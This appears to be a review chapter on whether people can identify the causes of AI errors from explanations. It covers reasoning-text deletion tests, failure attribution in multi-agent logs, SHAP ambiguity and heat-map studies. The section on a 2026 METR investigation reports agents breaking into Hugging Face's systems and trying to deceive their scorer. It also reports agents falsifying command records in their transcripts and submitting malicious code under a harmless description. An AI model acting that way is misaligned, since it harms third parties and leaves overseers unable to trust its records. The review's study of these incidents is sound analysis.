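### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences matter. They call each sentence of a reasoning text a step. To find out whether a target step *s*ₜ depends on an earlier step *s*꜀, they delete *s*꜀, leave the question and all the other earlier steps in place, and let the model write the next step again. The target depends on the deleted step if the new sentence differs in meaning from the original:

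*s*꜀ → *s*ₜ if and only if *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀)

Here *M*(…) is the next sentence that the model writes after question *q* and the listed steps, and ≉ means "does not mean the same as". This is the flip test applied to a sentence instead of a feature. It doesn't work for the step just before the target, because the model would write the deleted sentence again.

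The researchers set the models to choose the most probable continuation every time, so a change in the target could not come from random sampling. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted step as causal if the rating was 2 or less and as not causal if it was 8 or more, and they excluded the cases in between. Levy and colleagues checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

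The reasoning texts came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which each solved 15 grade-school maths problems. From these 30 texts the researchers made 50 questions. Each question showed a reasoning text up to the target step, with four earlier steps marked as options, exactly one of which was causal. As a hint, participants also saw how the target step would have begun without the causal step.

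The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and those who scored well received a bonus. They typically spent 44 seconds on a question. Their average accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Levy and colleagues found no detectable improvement in accuracy among people with a scientific background, more education or more experience of AI, or when people took longer to answer.

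Pooling the answers helped somewhat. The most popular option was correct on 40% of the 50 questions, which is better than guessing. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was also correct only 40% of the time. The abstract gives 42% for these 25 questions, but 42% of 25 is not a whole number, so the 40% in the results section must be right.

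Accuracy also varied with the model, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3, although Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal. With only about 25 questions for each model, a few unusual questions could have produced much of the difference.

### The sprint question

One of the problems asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The participants saw these steps, some of which are paraphrased here:

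1. **(A)** A remark that James is doing sprints.
2. **(B)** The facts from the question: three sprints, three times a week, 60 metres each.
3. A reminder that the task is to find the weekly total.
4. **(C)** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. **(D)** A proposal to start by understanding the parts of the problem.
6. A restatement that he runs three sprints per session and has three sessions a week.

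The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without the causal step, the model would have begun "So first, maybe I should find".

The correct answer is C, although B is the natural choice because it is the only option that contains the number 60. Deleting B still leaves that number in the question. Deleting C apparently leads the model to stop listing facts and start planning the calculation. D seems to serve much the same purpose as C, yet deleting D made no difference, and it's hard to see how a reader could have known that.

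A reader who chose B was marked wrong but may have been right about the model. The model could have taken the 60 from B when it wrote the target step, even if it would have found the number in the question had B been missing. When two causes are each enough on their own, the flip test can miss the one the model used, because it only finds steps the model could not do without.

The dependence is stranger in another question, where Kylar is buying 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model works out a total of $64 and then writes the target step, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this step depended on the one that calculates the discounted price, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model goes on to give the total instead of writing the target step. Levy and colleagues take results like this as evidence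 that the models use language by very different rules from people.

That may be so, but their method could also count the opening words as a cause when they had hardly any influence. If a model is almost equally likely to question its total or to announce it, a tiny change anywhere in the text could change which is more likely, and a model that always picks the most probable continuation would then write a completely different sentence. The researchers could check this by sampling many continuations with and without the opening words and comparing how often the model questions its total. The block animals' background, which flipped some predictions in no consistent direction, raised a similar problem.

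In other questions, the readers made an avoidable mistake. In one text, the model has to calculate that Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep, because it has four times as many as Seattle and Seattle has 20. Most participants chose the early step where the model states that Charleston has four times as many, which they could have ruled out by checking for repetition. The model repeats this fact in the sentence just before the target, so deleting the early mention removes no information. The causal step was "Seattle has 20 sheep."

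The experiment's main limitation as evidence about explaining failures is that the models solved all 15 problems, so every question was about what influenced a sentence in a correct solution. Someone who scores 29% on this test might still be very good at finding the line where a solution goes wrong, because she can check the arithmetic herself. The problems were also easy enough that the models may not have needed most of their reasoning text. On a hard problem, individual sentences might matter more, and in more predictable ways.

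The result still matters for errors, because a false sentence in the reasoning may not have caused the wrong answer. Suppose the bank's language model lists the nurse's income as £20,000 when it is £30,000, and then rejects her application. The loan officer can easily see that the figure is wrong. To know whether it caused the rejection, she has to judge whether the decision depended on it, and Levy's participants were bad at that kind of judgement. She could instead correct the figure and let the model continue from there to see whether the decision changes.

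### Which agent went wrong, and when?

This kind of rerun is harder when a language model acts as an agent, taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages or running code, and seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Developers often combine several agents with different roles. When they fail at a task, somebody has to read the log of everything the agents wrote and did. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs and asked three experts on AI agents to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the crucial mistake.

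They begin with a precise definition. Let *τ* be a run, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replacing that action with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions, gives a new run *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

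Which step counts as the decisive error depends on how the later actions change once a step is corrected. For example, a team of agents might have to find the current price of a family ticket at a museum. At step 2 the browsing agent opens the gift shop's page by mistake and goes straight back. At step 6 it reads the price from last year's page, and at step 8 the writing agent reports that price. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 2 also corrects step 6, so the run succeeds and the harmless wrong click becomes the earliest decisive error. If the agents instead carry on as they otherwise would have, the run still fails after step 2 is corrected, and step 6 is the cause. The second reading is much more sensible, but nobody can apply it confidently without rerunning the agents, perhaps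 many times.

The experts followed each agent's reasoning in the logs and visited the websites it had used, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Their written guidelines differ from the formal definition. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the agent whose mistake was most serious, even if another agent had made a mistake earlier. They had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, and the guidelines allowed for some subjectivity. The labels are therefore careful opinions about the cause, and are less certain than labels based on a planted defect or a successful rerun.

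This work took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and some disagreement remained when they voted on one another's uncertain cases. They then discussed these cases until they all agreed, and each expert checked another's work. But they had divided the logs between them, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would independently blame the same step, which would be the most useful figure for a developer who plans to rely on a single engineer's reading.

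Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model, mostly GPT-4o, could find the mistakes the experts had labeled. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows the percentage of its answers that matched the experts' labels, averaged over trials in which it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task. The short logs have at most 10 steps and the long ones up to 130.

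| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |

(The 12.0% looks too low, because no team had more than five agents and an even choice among five is right 20% of the time.)

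Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step worked best for finding the step, with 14.2%. The abstract attributes both figures to a single best method. Random guessing would find the step about 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way, so 14.2% is a very small improvement. On the longest logs, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero with every method.

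These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's much stronger models may do far better. But better models won't solve the problem with the labels, because when a judge's answer differs from the experts', the judge could be wrong or could have found the real cause.

Looking at many failures together gave better results. On the long logs, which all came from one team of agents, every method identified the agent that the experts blamed most often. Such totals may be enough for a developer who wants to know which agent to improve, but like the bank's flip rates, they don't explain any single failure.

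### Agreeing on the answer but not on the reason

Researchers also sort language models' errors by type and report, for example, what share of a model's failures come from misreading the question. Beesetty (2026) set out to do this in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* and ended up questioning the method. He was interested in what he calls compositional collapse, in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and later drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted grade-school maths problems in eleven languages, and the language model Claude Sonnet 5 checked their reasoning for this and other kinds of failure.

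Native speakers of the eleven languages then judged 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly about whether the final answer was correct. For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also said whether the model's reasoning had included a key detail and then dropped it. They agreed with the inspector on this only 50.7% of the time, hardly more than chance.

Beesetty measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

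*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if the two raters' answers were unrelated. The inspector found a collapse in 66.2% of the 142 transcripts and the native speakers in 36.6%. Two unrelated raters with those habits would both say yes 24.2% of the time and both say no 21.4% of the time, so *p*ₑ is about 0.457. Kappa is then (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.093 before rounding. For the correctness of the answers it was 0.932, where 1 is perfect agreement.

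Each transcript had only one human judgement, so this could have meant that the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently. Beesetty therefore asked a second native speaker of each language to judge the same 142 transcripts. He also had the inspector judge them again, using the instructions that the people had received. The table gives his results for the 121 transcripts on which both native speakers gave a definite answer. The last two rows exclude 15 of these that the inspector labelled unclear under its new instructions.

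| Raters compared | Transcripts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First native speakers and original inspector | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second native speakers and original inspector | 121 | 0.094 |
| First native speakers and inspector with human instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second native speakers and inspector with human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the language model once it had the same instructions. Under the original instructions, the inspector had to look for evidence of several kinds of failure in every transcript, which probably made it more likely to find some. Those instructions also defined the failure more broadly and gave no example. Beesetty can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

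This is some of the more encouraging evidence about people's ability to read reasoning text. But the problems had only eight underlying structures, each round had one reviewer per language, and both rounds of reviewers saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. People can also agree on a wrong answer, as most of Levy's participants did when they settled on the same wrong step. Beesetty's reviewers agreed on a description of the text, that the model mentioned a detail and later ignored it. Nobody reran the models to test whether they would have answered correctly if they had kept the detail.

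The inspector's results also depended on the arbitrary order in which the analysis tried the categories of failure. The inspector had found evidence of more than one kind of failure in 50.1% of the wrong answers, but the analysis labeled each answer with only the first category that fitted. When Beesetty changed the order, the share of failures that the analysis attributed to collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Zhang's experts faced a similar difficulty when they had to blame one agent for a run in which several had made mistakes. If a failure has two causes, the evidence may not support singling out one of them.

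### A missing clause about puppies

In one part of Beesetty's data, the native speakers understood the models' failures better than the inspector did. The English version of a problem about spotted puppies says that each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The official answer counts all 702 of Ibrahim's puppies as spotted and gets 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali version gives no reason to count those 702, so a model working from it would get 99 out of 900, or 11%.

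On this problem and a close variant, all twelve models' answers in Bengali and Chinese were marked wrong. The inspector and the human reviewers both examined 32 of the transcripts in these languages. The inspector blamed a collapse in 27 of them, the first group of reviewers in 4, and the second group in 8. One reviewer in the second group noted, without being asked, that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention their spots.

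That reviewer correctly identified the cause, which was a fault in the question. The other translations provide a rough check, since they kept the clause and none had a success rate of zero. The reasoning text helped because it showed which puppies the model had counted, and the reviewer could compare this with a short question in her own language without needing to know which sentence had influenced which.

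### Inferring the reasons of agents that nobody can watch

Investigators of a real incident have much more text to work with and no official answer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside attempt to work out what the agents were doing and why. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

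They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and compare what an agent told the others with what it wrote in its reasoning and what it then did.

This comparison explained some behaviour that would have been hard to explain from knowing only how the scoring worked. To pass an exercise, an agent had to submit a secret code. The agents found a formula that produced the codes within hours, but then spent days looking for ways to deceive the scoring system. Their reasoning text and messages show that they did this because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any code they had obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the codes would have been accepted.

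The inference is fairly strong because the same expectation appears in private reasoning and in messages, and it fits what the agents did over several days. METR also needed less from the text than Levy's test required, because it had to recognise a recurring concern without working out which sentence had led to the next.

METR is more cautious about other conclusions. It says that the break-in "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer, and it could not determine why some agents thought that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to their exercises. It also lists several reasons to doubt its own reading:

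- About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, so that they appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it can't rule out successful tampering that it missed.
- Most transcripts had small gaps, and some seemed to end early.
- Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself one of the models involved in the incident. They could check only part of its work.

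GPT-5.6 Sol made some plain mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model was lying about the other agents but doubts that it would have noticed such lies. METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

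Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would leave part of the cause unexplained. METR points to the exercises as one cause, because their creators estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way, and an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat. One researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but checking this was outside the scope of the investigation. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR treats the search for such root causes as separate from the study of how the agents' reasoning developed. That search would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it. Investigators would need access to the training as well as the transcripts to do this.

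## Why do people misidentify the causes?

A loan officer may fail to work out why a model rejected a nurse's loan application because the explanation she was given omits something she needs to know or fits several causes equally well. She may also read her own reasons into the explanation, stop looking too soon, or have seen too few decisions to tell a cause from a coincidence. Each of these possibilities has some support, but they are hard to separate because most studies record only that people got the answer wrong, and any of them could produce the same wrong answer.

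### Explaining the model without explaining the error

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that people can't recognise a model's error from an explanation alone. For an applicant *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the truth (whether she would repay) and *g*(*x*) the model's prediction. The model's error is then

*z*(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise

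The argument has five steps:

1. The usual methods compute an explanation from *g* alone. Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals all come from the model, and none of them uses the truth about this applicant.
2. Once the model and the applicant are given, the explanation therefore adds no information about *f*(*x*).
3. Whether the model is wrong depends on *f*(*x*) as well as on *g*(*x*).
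4. So someone who already sees the prediction, and knows nothing about lending, can't use the explanation to find errors. She does best by accepting every prediction.
5. To do better, she has to supply knowledge of her own, for example that a nurse who changes hospitals seldom loses her income.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who can't read any human language and is using a model that sorts articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the sports label, and so predict the model's outputs better. But the alien still can't tell whether an article is really about sport.

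People's own knowledge can also be wrong. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a useful sign that a review is fake, because all the hotels were in Chicago and people who invent a review are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted will probably think it irrelevant and distrust a correct prediction.

The second step is a little too strong for real users because it assumes they know all of *g*, while the loan officer sees one prediction at a time. If a chart shows that the nurse only just missed the threshold, the officer has some reason to doubt the rejection even if she knows nothing about lending, since models tend to be wrong more often in close cases. That might lead her to ask for a second opinion, but not to overrule the model, which is presumably still right more often than not.

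More importantly, the argument is about noticing errors. A person only needs to know about *g* to name the feature that the model used, and Chen and colleagues also prove that an explanation can improve people's knowledge of *g*. The loan officer doesn't need to know about lending to find out that the model used the postcode, only to decide that it shouldn't have.

Their experiment changed what people knew while keeping the AI's predictions and explanations the same. The 242 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from two features, age and education. They saw eight profiles, each with a prediction and the feature that had supposedly mattered most, both invented by the researchers. The 106 participants who saw the features labelled only A and B agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names.

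Of those 136 people, 70 had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI in the four kinds of case that Chen and colleagues created.

| Prediction | Explained by education | Explained by age |
|---|---|---|
| High income for the well educated, low for the others | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| The reverse | 22.1% | 25.0% |

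The two figures in the first row differ significantly. The predictions were the same, so the explanation must have caused the difference, which means people did compare the explanation with their own beliefs. But the gap between the rows is about ten times as large, so they mostly compared the prediction with the one they would have made.

The experiment shows that people follow a model more when they can't judge it, as recommended in the fourth step. It can't show that knowledge helps people catch errors, because the profiles had no true answer, and Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't test their theorems directly.

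Missing knowledge can explain why people fail to notice a model's errors, but it explains much less about why they name the wrong feature as the cause. Shen and Huang gave their workers the correct label and told them that the classifier had chosen another, yet heat maps still made the workers worse at picking the label it had chosen. The block animals in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues required no outside knowledge, but people who saw highlighted concepts did worse than chance.

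### One chart for two opposite rules

Somebody who knows everything about lending still can't name the cause if the explanation fits more than one. Shapley values, the scores in a SHAP chart, provide a simple example. Suppose the nurse's application has two notable features, a new job and a harbour postcode, and the baseline is an applicant with neither, whom the model approves. Let *v* be 1 if the model rejects and 0 if it approves. The Shapley value of the new job is its average effect over the two orders in which one could add the features to the baseline:

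*φ*(job) = ½ [*v*(job only) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(postcode only)]

If the model rejects only applicants with both features, this score is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. If it rejects anyone with either feature, the score is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. The postcode also scores 0.5 in each case, because the two features are interchangeable in both rules.

| Rule | Job only | Postcode only | Both | Score of each feature | Nurse's result after changing one feature |
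|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if both are present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Approved |
| Reject if either is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Rejected |

The loan officer would see the same chart under both rules, so she could only guess which rule is true. The new job and the postcode are each a feature-specific cause under the first rule, because changing either one reverses the decision, but neither is a feature-specific cause under the second.

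The ambiguity remains even when SHAP starts from the average prediction for real applicants, as it usually does. Suppose the chart starts from a rejection rate of 19% and adds 40.5 percentage points for each of the two features. If the features occur independently, this fits a model that rejects applicants with either feature, provided each feature occurs in 10% of applicants. It also fits a model that rejects only applicants with both, provided each occurs in about 44%. To tell these models apart, the officer would have to know how common the features are and do the arithmetic.

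Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) warn in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that Shapley values hide interactions of this kind. They recorded six people thinking aloud as they used these values to study a loan model. All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much.

Other explanations are also ambiguous. A heat map that highlights an animal doesn't show whether the model used its colour or its shape. Readers found the causal sentence in a reasoning text only 29% of the time, and nothing in the text showed them which sentences the model didn't need to reach its answer.

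Even people who reason carefully will draw the wrong conclusion from an unfaithful explanation. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, gradient maps highlighted the tag on dog photographs even for a model that ignored it, so anyone who trusted the maps would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the tag.

If an explanation is ambiguous, careful readers should split between the answers that fit it, and one extra fact, such as the result of changing the postcode, should show which one is right. If the explanation is unfaithful, careful readers should give the same wrong answer, and studying it further shouldn't help them. To distinguish these patterns, studies have to report which wrong answers people gave, not only average accuracy.

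### Assuming that the model thinks as people do

People might also agree on a wrong answer because they share the same expectations. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would. When they see a heat map, they compare it with the regions they themselves would have highlighted to justify each possible label. The theory combines the two using Bayes' rule:

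P(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ p(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*)

P(*c* | *x*) is how likely people think it is, before seeing any explanation, that the AI gave picture *x* the label *c*. The other term on the right measures how well the heat map *e* fits that label:

p(*e* | *c*, *x*) = *λ* exp(−*λ*(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the similarity between the AI's map and the map people would draw for *c*, where 1 is a perfect match. The parameter *λ* sets how quickly the fit declines as the maps diverge, and it is the only one the researchers fitted to people's answers.

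Suppose that, without a heat map, people think there is a 70% chance that the AI labeled a picture "toaster" and a 30% chance that it labeled it "quill". They then see a heat map. Its similarity to the regions they would mark for a quill is 0.8, and its similarity to the regions they would mark for a toaster is 0.3. If *λ* is 5, the map fits "quill" about 12 times as well as "toaster", and their belief in "quill" rises from 30% to 84%.

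Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 30 of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Participants saw two labels for each photograph and chose the one they thought the classifier had given. One group of 46 also saw heat maps, and another of 41 did not. Separate groups made the human maps by marking the regions they thought were important for each label.

Without heat maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, so they greatly overestimated the classifier. Heat maps made their predictions 14 percentage points more accurate on pictures the classifier got wrong, and about 3 points less accurate on the others. The theory's predictions for individual pictures correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). Some of this agreement is due to the starting beliefs, which came from the first group's answers to the same pictures. But a version of the theory that used only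 those beliefs predicted people's answers significantly less well.

This is good evidence that people compare a heat map with what they would have highlighted, but weaker evidence that they assume the AI shares their reasons. Anyone who expects an image classifier to be accurate will choose the true label, however they think it works.

The theory implies, worryingly, that people should learn least from an explanation when the model relies on a spurious feature that no person would use. If the map for a wolf highlights only the snow, it looks nothing like what people would mark for either "wolf" or "husky", so it fits both labels about equally badly and people's beliefs hardly change. However, participants in the husky experiments did learn about the snow, probably because they saw it highlighted in several pictures. The theory can't account for this kind of learning because it treats each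 picture separately.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) studied how people judge explanations from a language model that answers questions about a short passage. Its 136 participants judged whether each of eight answers was right, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the words that an attribution method had scored highest. Others saw words that people had highlighted in an earlier part of the study, but were told that these came from the AI.

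Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful, even though words chosen by a person can't show what a model computed. They may have been judging by plausibility, but the task was to check an answer against a passage, and the human highlights may have been better at pointing to the right sentence. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, but some groups had as few as 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

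People who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to do better. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people accept an explanation when it matches their own sense of what is relevant, and call this "explanation confirmation bias". But they note that when an AI is wrong half the time, distrusting it helps, whatever the reason for the distrust.

A better test would use a faithful explanation of a model that relies on something unexpected. People should still name the feature they would have used if their own expectations are the problem, but they should succeed if the problem is unfaithful explanations. The experiment by Baer and colleagues comes close to this test. Even with fully correct highlighting, most people didn't name the pattern the AI used. But the highlighting showed only which part of the curve mattered, not which property of it, so it may also have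 been ambiguous.

### Thinking that one understands

People often believe they know how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues tested whether Shapley values produce this illusion in people without technical training. Forty participants worked under supervision on a video call, and 107 worked online alone. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default, and coloured shading showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. They could also view other requests, or invent one and see its prediction.

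Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. The table gives the mean ratings that Chromik and colleagues report.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
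| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants had to say what the model would predict for new requests. On average, they answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly under supervision and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

The large drop at the end is not very surprising, because people who have just learned that they got five of eight questions wrong will probably lower their rating. The drop after writing an explanation is better evidence of an illusion, since nobody had yet told participants that they were wrong. But it was significant only in the supervised group, which spent longer on the task. The online group also rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any Shapley values. Seeing the values therefore raised their rating by at most 0.42, and some of that increase could have come from the extra time they spent with the model.

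It's also unclear how inaccurate these ratings were. A rating of 4 meant that participants thought they understood the relative importance of the features. Someone could be right about this and still misjudge whether a particular applicant's risk was between 40% and 60% or between 60% and 80%.

Overconfidence can explain why people stop looking too early, but not why they settle on one wrong feature instead of another. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues, for example, missed most of the planted faults but were confident that they understood the charts. If overconfidence holds people back, showing them their mistakes and letting them try again should help a great deal. One of Chromik's participants expected to do much better on a second attempt, but none of the participants got one.

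### Seeing the whole formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested an explanation that was both faithful and unambiguous. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw this formula, and others saw only the model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments, all eight features of each, and the same predicted prices.

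In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. The model was more accurate than they were, but they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula.

Participants then saw a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million for all three, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's price, but it made those estimates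 less accurate.

The screen showed participants the model's exact formula, which contained the cause of the mistake. Participants also had the relevant knowledge, since people who had no model gave lower estimates for both unusual apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the detail in the formula overwhelmed people, so they didn't notice how odd the apartment was. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants had in the earlier experiments. In a fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

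These results show that attention was an important part of the problem. It is less clear that too much information distracted people, because a formula with two features is little to take in. Seeing how the model calculates a price may instead make the price look justified. The note would help in that case too, by giving people a reason to doubt the calculation. In the bar-exam study, the people who saw the most information followed a discriminatory model most often, which is consistent with either explanation.

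People who saw the eight-feature formula made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. This favours the overload explanation, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. A more direct test would show irrelevant details to people who can't see the formula. They should also become worse at catching the model's mistake if overload is the problem, but not if the formula misleads people by making the price look justified.

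### Numbers and categories

Some features may be harder to understand than others, whatever explanation people are given. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the output of an app that calculates whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The app used two categorical features (gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty) and three numerical ones (body weight, units of alcohol and drinking duration).

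Participants practised on 40 cases, learning the right answer each time, and then judged another 40 without feedback. During practice, one group saw counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A second group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Across both sets of cases, the counterfactual group averaged 63.6% correct, the second group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant.

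Each case directed people's attention to one feature. People were most accurate when that feature was gender. In the second set of cases, they were also more accurate with stomach-fullness than with weight or duration. Accuracy improved from the first set to the second for the categorical features (gender and stomach-fullness) but not for the numerical ones (weight and duration).

The gap between categorical and numerical features didn't depend on the type of explanation and also appeared in the control group. So people seem to have had trouble learning how the numerical features worked, not just trouble reading explanations about them. Warren and colleagues think the number of possible values may matter more than whether a feature is numerical. Both categorical features had only two values, while the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different durations. People were more accurate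 about units of alcohol, which took far fewer values, than about weight or duration.

This also makes sense for causes. Someone who wonders whether gender affected the app's result has only one alternative to consider. With body weight, she also has to judge how large a change would alter the result, and that depends on how much the person drank. But this difficulty can't explain every failure, because nearly all the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues missed the duplicated names for one type of employer, and employer type is a categorical feature.

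### Learning from a few examples

People who reason sensibly may still misidentify causes because they have too little evidence. The loan model in the study by Chromik and colleagues used seven features, five with two possible values, one with three and one with four. That allows 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 different applicants, and participants saw 16 at a time.

The people who thought aloud found it hard to know what they could conclude from so few examples. Some couldn't decide whether to generalise from an unusual case. Some remembered combinations, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also made a difference. Others assumed that increasing a feature would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model "illogical" when it didn't.

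One participant looked for rules that "always apply", and participants who studied the block animals similarly dismissed colour because there were exceptions. Expecting a cause to have no exceptions is natural with simple machines, but it works badly with a model that combines several features. Suppose a harbour postcode raises an applicant's chance of rejection from 20% to 50%. An officer who reasons this way and looks at ten unrelated harbour applicants will almost certainly conclude that the postcode doesn't matter, because the chance that all ten were rejected is only about one in a thousand.

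More examples don't always help, because features often occur together. If every applicant the officer has seen had either both a new job and a harbour postcode or neither, she can't tell whether the model requires both features or only one, even after a thousand decisions. Changing one feature of one application would settle it, and takes less work than learning how the model behaves in general. In Chromik's study, a person could test every single-feature change to an applicant with ten edits (five for the two-valued features, two for the three-valued one and three for the four-valued one).

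Chromik's participants could make such edits, and those who thought aloud often did. But they were then tested on predicting the model's output for new applicants, which required a much broader understanding. The practitioners in the bird study by Balayn and colleagues had to identify the causes of errors, but they couldn't edit the photographs. So neither study shows how much editing the inputs and seeing the results helps people identify a cause.

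### Is the problem the explanations or the people?

The explanations could be causing many of these failures. If so, people should do well when given a faithful explanation that fits only one cause. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed either the explanation or what people knew, while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
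| Colin and colleagues, wolves and huskies | Type of heat map | Classifier and task | 62.9% correct without maps, up to 84.1% with them |
| Sixt and colleagues | Type of display | Model and questions | 32.2% correct with concepts, 80.8% with a grid, 84.5% with counterfactuals |
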